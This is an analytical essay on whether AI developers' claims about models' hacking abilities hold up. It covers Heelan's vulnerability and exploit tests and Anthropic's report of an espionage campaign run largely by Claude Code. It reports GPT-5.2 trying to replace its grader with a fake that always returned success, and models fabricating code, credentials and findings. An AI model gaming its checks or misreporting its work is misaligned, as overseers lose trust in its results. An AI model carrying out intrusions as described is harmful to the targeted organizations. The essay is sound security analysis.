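# Security practitioners' skepticism toward AI developers' cyber capability claims

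## What AI developers claim about hacking, and how security practitioners check claims

Large language models can write and run code, and the companies that build the most capable ones, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, regularly publish claims about how well their models can break into computer systems. Many people who work in computer security doubt these claims, in whole or in part. Most of the doubters are practitioners, meaning people who are paid to attack, defend or investigate real systems, or to maintain widely used software. The AI-risk community is more receptive to the claims. It consists of researchers, evaluators, forecasters and advocates, inside and outside these companies, whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI.

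AI developers make four kinds of claims about hacking. They publish reports on criminals and spies who misused their models. They publish test scores, usually in a system card, the document released with a new model that describes its abilities and risks. They announce flaws that their models found in real software. And they warn about what the next models will be able to do. Arguments over all four use the same few technical terms, which are easiest to learn through an example of an attack.

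### An intrusion from start to finish

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from a large US government contractor, divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Suppose the target is a manufacturer and the objective is its design files. The attacker first scans the company's internet addresses and finds a file-transfer server running an old version of its software. That version has a vulnerability, a flaw that could let someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. To get in, the attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. If the software's maker already knows about the flaw, there is probably a CVE for it, which is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a patch that the manufacturer never installed. A vulnerability the maker does not know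 about is called a zero-day, and it has no fix yet.

Once inside, the attacker installs a small program that connects to an internet domain the attacker controls, which provides lasting access. A second flaw raises the program's privileges from ordinary user to administrator. The attacker copies stored passwords, uses them to move to other machines, reaches the file server and uploads the designs overnight.

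Weeks later an investigator finds the program. Its file hash (a short fingerprint of the file's contents) and the domain it called are indicators of compromise (IoCs), traces that other companies can search for in their own networks. The investigator also labels each step of the intrusion with an entry from MITRE ATT&CK, the standard public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, so that analysts elsewhere can compare it with other intrusions.

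Defenders also look for flaws. If the manufacturer had run a scanner on its server beforehand, it might have received dozens of warnings, and someone would have had to check each one because many might have been false positives, or reported vulnerabilities that aren't real.

Breaking into a real company without permission is a crime, so developers mostly test their models on substitutes. In a capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, the solver breaks a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network where testers can try a multi-step attack from start to finish. In both settings, the result depends on the scaffolding, meaning the tools, prompts and control code that let a model act over many steps. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing with scaffolding suited to the systems that others will probably build with the model, since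 a model tested without scaffolding may look weaker than it would be when an attacker uses it.

The last term, uplift, is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the tools already available, so it depends on which tools count as already available. Google compares against a baseline without generative AI, so a model can give a great deal of uplift even if a free rival would give the same. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, Anthropic concluded that Fable gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when the safeguards flag a request. A model can give no uplift by this comparison and still help an attacker considerably, provided its predecessor did too. When practitioners and developers argue about uplift without naming the baseline, both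 can be right because they may be using different ones.

### What developers publish, and why

The best-known misuse report is Anthropic's November 2025 account of an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. Anthropic believed the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, and said that Anthropic's own model largely ran the campaign. OpenAI publishes similar reports. In these cases, the developer has evidence that nobody else has, the record of what the attacker typed and what the model did in response.

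AI models' scores on hacking tests have risen so fast that the rise itself is used as an argument. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A year later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten a much harder test, the most difficult cyber range that the UK government's AI Security Institute had built.

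Announcements of vulnerabilities drew the most attention in April 2026, when Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later reported that GPT-6 Astra had found and used two zero-days in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, during a test that did not require them.

OpenAI has also warned about its models' cyber capabilities in advance. In December 2025 it said it would plan as though each new model could reach the level it calls High, meaning the model could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It began treating a deployed model as High in February 2026. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the company could not rule out the next level up, Critical, for Astra. OpenAI confirmed that rating on September 1. By the company's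 own grading, both warnings came true within weeks or months.

These levels explain much of what developers publish. A safety framework is a developer's written policy that ties safeguards to measured abilities, so the developer has to measure those abilities and justify how it responds to the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misuse before the company releases a High model. A model is Critical if it can, with no person involved, find unknown flaws of every severity across many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. At that level the framework also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. A model crosses Google's single cyber threshold when it gives enough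 uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not include hacking in its table of thresholds. The company's cyber tiers are in a separate compliance framework, which it uses to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so some of the testing is tied to legal obligations. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques, but large operations still require people. A Tier 2 model conducts operations completely on its own and develops novel offensive capabilities.

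The companies' ratings can't be compared directly, so readers learn little from a headline about a "critical" model unless they know the definition behind it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI put Astra at its top level, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in its lower tier while calling it the strongest cyber model it had released. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but the definitions also differ. Skill at writing exploits is enough on its own to meet OpenAI's definition, whereas Anthropic's upper tier requires a model to carry out whole operations without people.

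### What practitioners accept as proof

To prove a vulnerability, the finder customarily sends the maintainer an input or a piece of code that triggers the flaw. The maintainer runs it and sees the same result, and a patch follows, usually with a CVE. How much this proves varies. Jones's *The Scariest Thing About Anthropic Is How Well they make Fear Resonate* describes a spectrum from harmless correctness bugs, through bugs that only crash the program and bugs that let an attacker corrupt its memory, to bugs that work as part of a reliable exploit chain. A count of "vulnerabilities" may include all of these.

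Timing also makes claims hard to check. Publishing an exploit before the patch is out gives it to attackers, so developers tend to announce first and release the proof later. When OpenAI announced the two V8 zero-days, it was still reporting them to the maintainers, so outsiders had to take them on trust or wait.

In November 2025, an offensive security specialist who goes by djnn complained that Anthropic's espionage report did not follow the conventional form of a threat report. According to the complaint, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, such reports normally give the domain names linked to the campaign, file hashes that readers can look up in shared malware databases, the attackers' email and internet addresses with dates, the tools they used, a mapping to ATT&CK and a set of recommendations. These details are meant to let defenders look for the same intruder.

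Reports on AI-assisted hacking can meet this standard. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published a report, with indicators, on a hacking group that it believed was using language models. OpenAI mapped attackers' behavior to ATT&CK in its own report that month. However, domains and hashes can establish only that an intrusion happened, not that a model carried it out. Volexity inferred the use of a model from several clues, such as nonsensical decisions and the tempo and variety of the campaigns, and conceded that no single clue could be conclusive. The developer's logs would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

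For a test score, the equivalent of a reproducible exploit is a method described in enough detail to show what the score means. Anthropic's system card describes its methods fairly well. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 245 of 250 trials on Firefox 147 (98%), but the card explains that the model started from crashes an earlier model had found and attacked the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally contains an attack. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 V8 vulnerabilities with several defenses left on, it reached full code execution in 222 of 410 runs, about 54%. The two tests differ in other ways too, but a reader who saw only the 98% would get the wrong idea of what an attacker could do to a real browser. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI then built a new set of 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities because it was worried that the model had seen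 the answers in training.

### Distrust, and who profits from a threat

Practitioners were suspicious of threat estimates from companies selling the remedy long before AI developers began making claims about hacking. Early in 1992, news spread of Michelangelo, a virus that would overwrite data on infected computers on March 6, the artist's birthday. John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, gave reporters estimates as high as five million infected machines. The virus did real damage, but reports of lost data numbered between ten and twenty thousand.

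Jones, chief security officer at the security company Ontinue, thinks Anthropic has learned to do the same. He argues that when ordinary corporate buyers read that a developer tested a model for its usefulness to attackers, they mostly conclude that the model must be very capable. He says this works on security chiefs, compliance teams, and the policymakers and journalists who spread the message. Anthropic also has a product to sell them, Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code and suggest patches. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that open models would be "regulated out of existence". Meta published open models at the time, so it had a stake as well.

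Developers can also have reason to understate their models' cyber abilities. A developer racing its competitors benefits from rating its model just below the threshold for stricter safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group at first, and warned customers that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work. It was still able to release the model on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but a lower rating would have spared it some of the delays and restrictions.

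Security companies also have a commercial stake in the dispute. Booz Allen urged the United States to speed up its work on AI for both attack and defense, which is the sort of work contractors like Booz Allen do. Ontinue sells an AI-powered monitoring service and competes for attention with the developers that Jones criticizes. Firms that charge for finding flaws by hand have an obvious reason to hope that models do it badly. Nearly everyone in the dispute has an interest of this kind, which doesn't make their claims wrong.

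### Five different objections

Critics often run several complaints together, in one post or even one sentence. They need separating, because different evidence would answer each.

- The developer gave no evidence. One consultant wrote of Anthropic's espionage report that it offered defenders not a single IoC and was "90% Flex 10% Value". Publishing the missing material would meet this objection. Until then the claim is unproven, which is different from false.
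- The test was unrealistic. Here the critic accepts the score and doubts that it carries over to networks with working defenses and people watching. A harder test helps, and a real intrusion helps more.
- The developer overstated the threat. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported experts' view that well-worn security controls and policy choices can largely contain the risk. The security professional Daniel Card made a rougher version of the point: most organizations cannot enforce decent passwords or patch the servers they know about, and attackers already wreck them with simple scripts. That argument can be turned around, since targets so weak would also fall to a mediocre machine that never tires.
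- The developer understated the threat. Booz Allen held that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers will use them with tools and scaffolding.
- The claim is marketing. This concerns motive and is the weakest of the five as evidence, because a company profits from an alarming claim whether or not the claim is true. Jones concedes as much, writing that "the underlying concern isn't manufactured".

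Practitioners disagree about which of these apply. Djnn found Anthropic's espionage report suspect throughout. A threat researcher at the security firm Huntress found it interesting that attackers were automating the dull parts of their work. The veteran researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model at all. Some of the disagreement follows from their jobs. An exploit writer wants to know whether the code runs, while a threat analyst wants to know whether there is anything to search for. A security chief has to justify a budget, and a software maintainer has to read whatever reports the models produce. Given this much disagreement within one profession, it would be hasty to assume that the security and AI-risk communities differ mainly in how they judge evidence.

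## Sean Heelan's tests of models on vulnerability research, 2024 to 2026

Sean Heelan, an exploit researcher with an Oxford doctorate on generating exploits automatically, showed in March 2024 that a claim by Anthropic's security chief about Claude 3 Opus was wrong. In 2025 and 2026 he published detailed evidence that newer models could do real work in his field. Each time he released enough material for others to check his findings.

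### The 2024 claim about Claude 3 Opus

On March 8, 2024, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote on X that he had asked Claude 3 Opus to act as a cyberdefense assistant and look for one class of vulnerability. He said that even with this "trivial prompting", the model identified a flaw that Google's zero-day research team, Project Zero, had described a month after the model's training data ended. The timing was meant to show that the model had not memorized the answer. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's CISO drinks the AI Kool-Aid, sees it spill on his face*, Clinton also said that Opus could find the kind of complex vulnerabilities that advanced hacking groups use.

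The flaw, CVE-2023-0266, was in the Linux kernel's sound code. Two threads that change the same data at the same time can corrupt it, so each is supposed to take a lock first, which makes the other wait. Two routes through the code lead to the function that changes a sound setting. An earlier function takes the lock on the ordinary route, but nothing takes it on the route that serves 32-bit programs. To find the bug, a reader has to follow both routes across two files and notice that the second is missing the lock.

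Heelan read the chat that Clinton had shared and found that Opus had reported something else, which didn't appear to be a bug, and that its patch would not have fixed CVE-2023-0266. When he reran the prompt, he got a different false positive. He then published three tests, with the code to repeat them, in *claude_opus_cve_2023_0266*. First he gave Opus both files, and it answered that the code seemed to use locks correctly. Next he pointed it to the vulnerable code path and asked whether anything there took the lock. Opus answered yes and named a function. When he asked to see that function, Opus printed it with two lines that the real code did not contain, one taking the lock and one releasing it. Locking there would not have prevented the problem anyway. Finally he told Opus exactly how to find the bug, and it still failed.

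The second test is the most damaging. It only required checking a short list of functions for one call, which takes no insight into security. A tool that invents a safeguard is worse than one that misses bugs, because it can persuade its user that dangerous code is safe.

Clinton first replied that the output varied and that the model found the problem "about half of the time". Heelan answered that the model had not found the problem at all. On March 11 Clinton said he had written the post for "a broad, non-expert audience" and apologized for the churn. Alex Matrosov, who runs the firmware security company Binarly, agreed that the whole analysis was wrong, but also called Claude 3 the best model so far for analyzing code.

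Other results from 2024 fit Heelan's. ZeroPath, a company that sells AI code scanning, describes a study in which GPT-4 judged pairs of functions that were identical except for a flaw in one. It labeled both functions correctly in 12.94% of pairs, while random guessing would give 25%. The low score suggests it often gave both functions the same label because it couldn't tell them apart.

### OpenAI's o3 on the Linux kernel

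Fourteen months later Heelan was auditing ksmbd, a Linux kernel component that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. He had already found CVE-2025-37778 by hand in the ksmbd code that handles Kerberos logins. The bug is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how he used the bug as a benchmark for OpenAI's o3 model.

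Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and a short description of ksmbd. He told it to look for use-after-free bugs and to report nothing if in doubt. The model had no tools and could not run the code. In 100 runs, it found the bug 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and produced 28 false positives. (These add up to 102, which Heelan does not explain.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none. With samples this small, chance could easily explain the gap between 8 and 3, but probably not the gap between 8 and 0.

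Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands the server accepts. o3 found the Kerberos bug in only 1 run of 100, but the output of another run described a bug he hadn't known about. Two connections can share one session, and if one of them logs off, the server releases the user's record while the other may still be using it. OSV's *CVE-2025-37899*, the bug's entry in a public vulnerability database, links to the kernel fixes. From this report, Heelan also learned that his own proposed fix for the Kerberos bug was inadequate for the same reason. Some of o3's earlier reports had avoided his mistake.

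How useful these results are depends on who has to check the reports. On the smaller input, 8 of 36 reports (22%) were correct. If each run has an 8% chance of success, nine runs give about a 53% chance of finding the bug at least once (1 − 0.92⁹). Thirty-six runs raise that chance to 95% but also produce about ten false reports. On the larger input, at 1% per run, a 95% chance takes 299 runs. The 1% rate is based on a single success, so the true rate could be as high as about 5% or far below 1%.

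Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. He didn't show the calculation, but two useful reports in 100 runs would give roughly that figure if every other run counts as noise. Runs that report no bug use computing time but produce nothing an expert has to check, so there would be less to read than the ratio suggests. If there really were 50 wrong reports for each right one, and an expert needed 20 minutes to dismiss each, finding one bug would take about 17 hours of reading. Someone hunting for a remotely reachable kernel flaw might gladly spend that time, but a volunteer maintainer who received all 50 reports from strangers would not.

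In the thread *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* on Lobsters, a forum for programmers, one commenter complained that Heelan was using the word "find" very loosely. Another thought the result impressive but said that only someone as skilled as Heelan could have picked the right report out of the wrong ones. Heelan said that models were not about to replace experts, but that o3 was the first model worth an expert's time on real problems.

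### Exploits for QuickJS

Heelan had published no exploit for the ksmbd bug. In January 2026 he tested exploit writing directly, using agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 that could run programs and use a debugger. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) reported that the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Another of his agents, also built on Opus 4.5, had found the zero-day. He gave the exploit-writing agents a bug report and an input that triggered the flaw, but no advice on how to exploit it.

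Every version of the target placed its memory at random addresses and prevented data from being run as code. Heelan then added more defenses or set harder goals. The results below come from *Anamnesis*, the code and write-up he released with the post.

| Defenses or goal | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Table of function addresses left writable | Solved | Solved |
| Table made read-only | Solved | Solved |
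| Plus checks on which functions the program may call indirectly | Solved | Solved |
| Plus a protected hardware copy of return addresses | Solved | Solved |
| Plus a sandbox, with file access removed from QuickJS | Solved | Not tried |
| Read-only table and sandbox; exploit must contact a server and write a file | Solved | Solved |
| Same goal, with no memory offsets fixed in advance | Solved | Failed |

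Most successes took less than an hour. A run had a budget of 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus. For the hardest set-up, which Opus did not try, Heelan doubled the budget and ran four GPT-5.2 agents at once. One succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That agent cost about $50, and all four together cost about $150. Heelan stopped the experiment as soon as one agent succeeded, so the result can't be read as a 25% success rate. He also warned that ten runs, his usual number, were too few to rank the two models.

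A program checked the exploits. When the goal was to open a command shell, for example, the program waited for a network connection that QuickJS could not make by itself, so a connection proved the exploit had worked. Heelan wrote that without such a check, agents given a hard task return "all sorts of false positives and other nonsense". Some checks were weaker. For the last task in the table, he had Opus 4.5 judge whether an exploit relied on fixed offsets, and in one run GPT-5.2 tried to replace the software that queried Opus with a fake that always returned success.

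Automatic checking spares an expert the two days of reading that fifty wrong attempts required in the o3 runs. Generating and rejecting them takes only computing time. Heelan concluded that states and criminal groups might soon be limited more by how many tokens they could buy than by how many hackers they employed. He was less sure about the later stages of an attack, such as moving through a victim's network. An agent can fail a thousand times on its own copy of QuickJS, but one wrong step in a live network may alert the defenders and end the operation.

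In *AI and Security*, the German technology site heise online contrasted the study's documentation with "Trust me, bro" reports about Chinese attackers. But Heelan acknowledged that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. The exploits also used known gaps in the defenses, as human exploit writers usually do. Harder targets gave worse results at first. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6, the next version of the model, turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit* describes a practitioner's week of coaxing Opus through an attack on an outdated version of V8. The strongest models have since closed much of the gap between easier and harder targets, as the ExploitBench scores of Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra show.

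Heelan asked developers to test models differently, by using billions of tokens to attack the Linux kernel and Firefox and publishing the number of exploits they got, even if it was zero. Anthropic did part of this with Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company measured the model by having it search for new zero-days. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark that includes the Linux kernel and varies the defenses, recorded 157 working exploits for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5. It measures exploitation but not the search for unknown flaws.

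### Practitioners who thought the field underrated AI

By then, some practitioners were warning that their colleagues' skepticism was out of date. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay published that October on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argued that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch after a flaw became known. When Anthropic said in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had found 500 zero-days in open-source software, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News took the claim for an advertisement. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, replied, "Do not bet against LLMs on this", in a comment that Willison (2026) republished.

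Ptacek made the full case on March 30 in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), posted with Erin Ptacek. He argued that models have absorbed huge amounts of source code and every documented type of bug, and that finding a vulnerability is largely matching those patterns and working out whether an attacker can reach the flaw. He added that each attempt either succeeds or fails. He described how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran the same simple prompt on every file in a project, then had the model check each report. According to Ptacek, almost all the reports that passed described real vulnerabilities.

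He worried more about neglected targets. Skilled attackers concentrate on browsers and phones because exploits for them are valuable, and this lack of interest in routers, printers and hospital systems has partly protected them. If expert attention becomes nearly free, attackers can target everything, including devices that someone has to patch in person.

None of Ptacek's contacts disputed the direction of his forecast, but two raised objections. One expected layered defenses to keep exploits difficult even after bugs became easy to find. Another pointed out that many techniques have never been written down, so models might not learn them. In the Hacker News thread *Vulnerability research is cooked* (2026), a reader complained of "very little actual data". The complaint was fair, because the main evidence came from Anthropic and the success rate was given without a count of the bugs the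 process missed.

Others accepted the capability but disputed its consequences. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, thought people were too quick to conclude that attackers had gained most. The Reformed Analyst, in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked*, argued that security teams already had more findings than they could handle, and that a large number of new, genuine ones would still leave them with a backlog. This is an objection to the idea that finding more bugs automatically makes software safer, but it does little to reassure anyone worried about attackers, because an attacker needs only one unfixed bug.

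Guido, chief executive of Trail of Bits, a security consultancy of about 140 people, estimated in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* that 95% of the staff were skeptical of his AI program or actively resisted it at first. He blamed experts' overconfidence in their own judgment, the threat to their professional identity, their intolerance of a machine's mistakes, and the difficulty of seeing how it reaches an answer. A year later, the firm's auditors were finding 200 bugs a week on suitable projects, up from about 15. AI first found about 20% of all the bugs the firm reported to clients, and a human auditor validated every one.

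Guido's numbers are more convincing than his argument about psychology, because experts who distrusted Claude 3 Opus in 2024 may have had all four biases and were still right. The numbers also have limits. He chose the projects where the method worked best, and a weekly count doesn't measure severity. In a conference talk of the same name, Guido said the bottleneck had moved from finding bugs to judging which ones matter.

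### Better models and better proof

Between 2024 and 2026, the models Heelan tested changed more than his standard of proof did. The clearest evidence is the ksmbd benchmark, where he kept the task the same and o3 found a bug eight times that Sonnet 3.5 never found. In 2024 he asked only whether Opus could identify a real bug, and it couldn't, even with his help. By 2026 he was asking models for exploits that worked against modern defenses, a much harder test, and they passed.

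Newer models also had better tools. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a post on the security researcher's blog nebelwelt, says that people in 2025 typically asked a chatbot to read a file and write a report, which mostly produced junk. An agent can run its exploit and revise it if it fails. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) likewise attributes the improvement to both stronger models and software that makes them test their findings.

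Developers moved closer to the standard practitioners already used. Clinton's evidence in 2024 was a chat transcript. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had validated every bug before reporting it and had focused on memory corruption because such bugs are relatively easy to confirm. This focus made the count more trustworthy, but it also means the strongest evidence concerns flaws that a program can check. We learn less from it about design mistakes, because someone must first decide what the system was supposed to do.

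## Anthropic's November 2025 report of an AI-run espionage campaign

Heelan's agents attacked a small program on his own machines, and he published enough for anyone to repeat the experiment. Two months earlier, on November 13, 2025, Anthropic had made a bigger claim based on evidence that only it could inspect. It announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into real organizations with little human help. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a "handful" of successful intrusions.

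### How the campaign worked

The attackers built a software framework that ran the campaign using Claude Code. It split each attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to separate instances of Claude, collected the results and tracked progress over several days. Claude operated hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. Nearly all were standard tools that professional testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and most were open source. The attackers wrote code mainly to connect these parts.

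Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked each target and entered it into the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Catalogued services and possible weak points, on several targets at once | Reviewed the results and chose the next step |
| 3. Breaking in | Found a vulnerability, wrote and tested an exploit, gained a foothold | Approved the use of the exploit |
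| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other systems | Reviewed them and authorized access to sensitive systems |
| 5. Stealing data | Searched databases, added a backdoor account, sorted the data by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records throughout | Used the records to resume work or hand it over |

The report's example of a break-in exploited a server-side request forgery vulnerability, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them, often to internal systems they can't reach directly. Claude wrote an exploit and confirmed that it worked by making the target contact a server the attackers controlled. Heelan's checking program used the same kind of proof.

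Anthropic said that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The framework could catch a false password by trying to log in with it, but someone had to judge whether a document was secret. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

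### The missing indicators

The most common complaint, which djnn and the consultant "Kostas T" made, was that the report gave defenders nothing to search for. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing defenses could detect them. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes him as writing, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." Anthropic did not name any of the open-source tools. The security news site BleepingComputer said it asked for technical information and got no answer (its article is reproduced in Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*).

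Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in response that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He said Anthropic did not want to give them to the general public, but didn't explain why. Private sharing helps the recipients, but a chemical manufacturer that isn't among them could not use the indicators to check its own network. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese state espionage, so the subject alone doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld its own.

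Beaumont's complaint is weak on one point, because publishing the tools' file hashes would add little if existing defenses already detect the tools. The hash of a popular scanner would also match every legitimate security test that used it. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) similarly asked whether defenders needed the indicators or mainly needed to understand the campaign's speed and scale. The addresses of the attackers' servers would have been more useful, since they could identify this particular group.

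Confirmation from a victim would also have supported the report. A commenter in the Tildes forum thread *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* wondered why nobody else involved had said anything. Companies and governments often keep quiet about breaches, so their silence is weak evidence against the report, but it left Anthropic as the only public source for the account.

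Reports from Volexity and OpenAI the previous month show other ways to document attackers' use of AI. Volexity published indicators and could document intrusions, but it had to infer that the attackers used AI. OpenAI could see directly what attackers asked its models to do. The Stack quotes its finding that they had used the models to write basic prototypes of command-and-control programs, which send instructions to infected machines. OpenAI judged this work consistent with malware of low to medium maturity.

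Anthropic made a much larger claim than either company and published less information that defenders could use. It later published indicators with some of its 2026 threat reports.

### How much of the work Claude did

The claim that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work drew the most attention, but Anthropic described that work in several ways. Its full report gave the figure as a share of "tactical operations", which leaves out strategy, while its blog post of the same title gave it as a share of "the campaign". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* pointed out the difference and said it was unclear whether Anthropic meant the same thing by both. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, later told Congress that AI had done 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks.

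Anthropic said it had analyzed the campaign's tempo, request volumes and patterns of activity, but gave no formula. Two examples in its report include times, which allow a rough test. For a break-in, Claude worked one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes. For the theft of a database, Claude worked two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. The human share of the working time could therefore be anywhere from about 1% (2 minutes against 4 hours) to about 14% (10 minutes against 1 hour, or 20 minutes against 2 hours). If short human times go with short AI times and long with long, the share is 3 to 5%.

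Measured by time, then, Claude's share of the work would probably be above 90%, so Anthropic must have measured something else. Counting the listed steps gives a result closer to Anthropic's figure. The human operator has 2 of the 16 steps in the break-in example and 2 of the 11 in the theft, or about 13% and 18%. The match may be a coincidence, and step counts are a poor measure of work because "approves exploitation" and "develops exploit chain" each count as one step.

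None of these measures count the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". Anthropic did not say how long it took. Suppose, for illustration, that one engineer spent 160 hours on it, and that the attackers then carried out both examples on all 30 targets. The operators would have worked for 3.5 to 15 hours and Claude for 90 to 300 hours.

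| Measure | Human share |
|---|---|
| Time in the two examples, all combinations | 1 to 14% |
| Steps listed in the two examples | 13% and 18% |
| Time on 30 targets, plus 160 hours to build the framework | 37 to 64% |
| Time on 300 targets, plus the same 160 hours | 9 to 18% |
| Approvals to move to exploitation, use stolen logins and take data | 100% |

The third row probably overstates Claude's role, because most of the intrusions failed and would not have reached the data theft. The fourth row shows why someone worried about the future may not care much about the framework. Attackers build it only once, so its share of the work shrinks with every target they add. Skeptics who count the work of building the framework and Anthropic staff who leave it out can agree on the facts of the campaign but disagree about how autonomous it was.

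Anthropic may have underestimated the human share of the work for two reasons. First, it could see only what happened on Claude, so its records would omit anything the attackers did by hand, with another model, or after passing their access to a second team. Second, the operators had to check Claude's claims. Anthropic said this required "careful validation of all claimed results", which is hard to reconcile with two to ten minutes of human work per break-in.

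Anthropic's blog post reported "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" for humans, a figure that is also easy to misread. Elsewhere Anthropic used "campaign" for the attack on a single target. If it meant that here, 30 targets could have required up to 180 decisions, though failed attacks would have needed fewer. Klein said that after Claude listed a target's systems, a person had to review the list before Claude tested them. "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic," he told CyberScoop. But the blog post had called the operation a large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". That phrase fairly describes the hours Claude spent working between approvals, but it is misleading about the operation as a whole, which people designed, built and supervised.

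#### The corrected speed

The blog post first said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the change at the foot of the page. At the original rate, 5,000 requests might take one second, while at two requests per second they would take about 42 minutes.

The correction also weakened Anthropic's argument that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model" because no human could match it. Several requests per second do rule out a person typing each one, but the Tildes commenter noted that this speed is normal for vulnerability scanners, which have no intelligence. The speed shows that the attackers automated their work, but not how much of the judgment came from Claude. Anthropic's other, better argument was that Claude had taken in far more data than it wrote, which suggests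 that it was analyzing stolen material and not just giving advice. Anthropic published no counts to support this either.

#### Whether models could do this at all

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted Anthropic's account because it didn't match his own experience. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why models would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time while everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". He also wanted to see logs.

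His comparison treats the share of the work Claude did as a success rate. Claude could have done 90% of the tasks and done many of them badly, and Anthropic's account suggests that it did. Claude reported invented results, and if a "handful" means five at most, the attackers breached no more than about 17% of their targets. Murray suggested that the invented results might explain the failed attacks. An attacker can also tolerate a tool that would frustrate a programmer, because a failed attempt matters little when there are 29 other targets.

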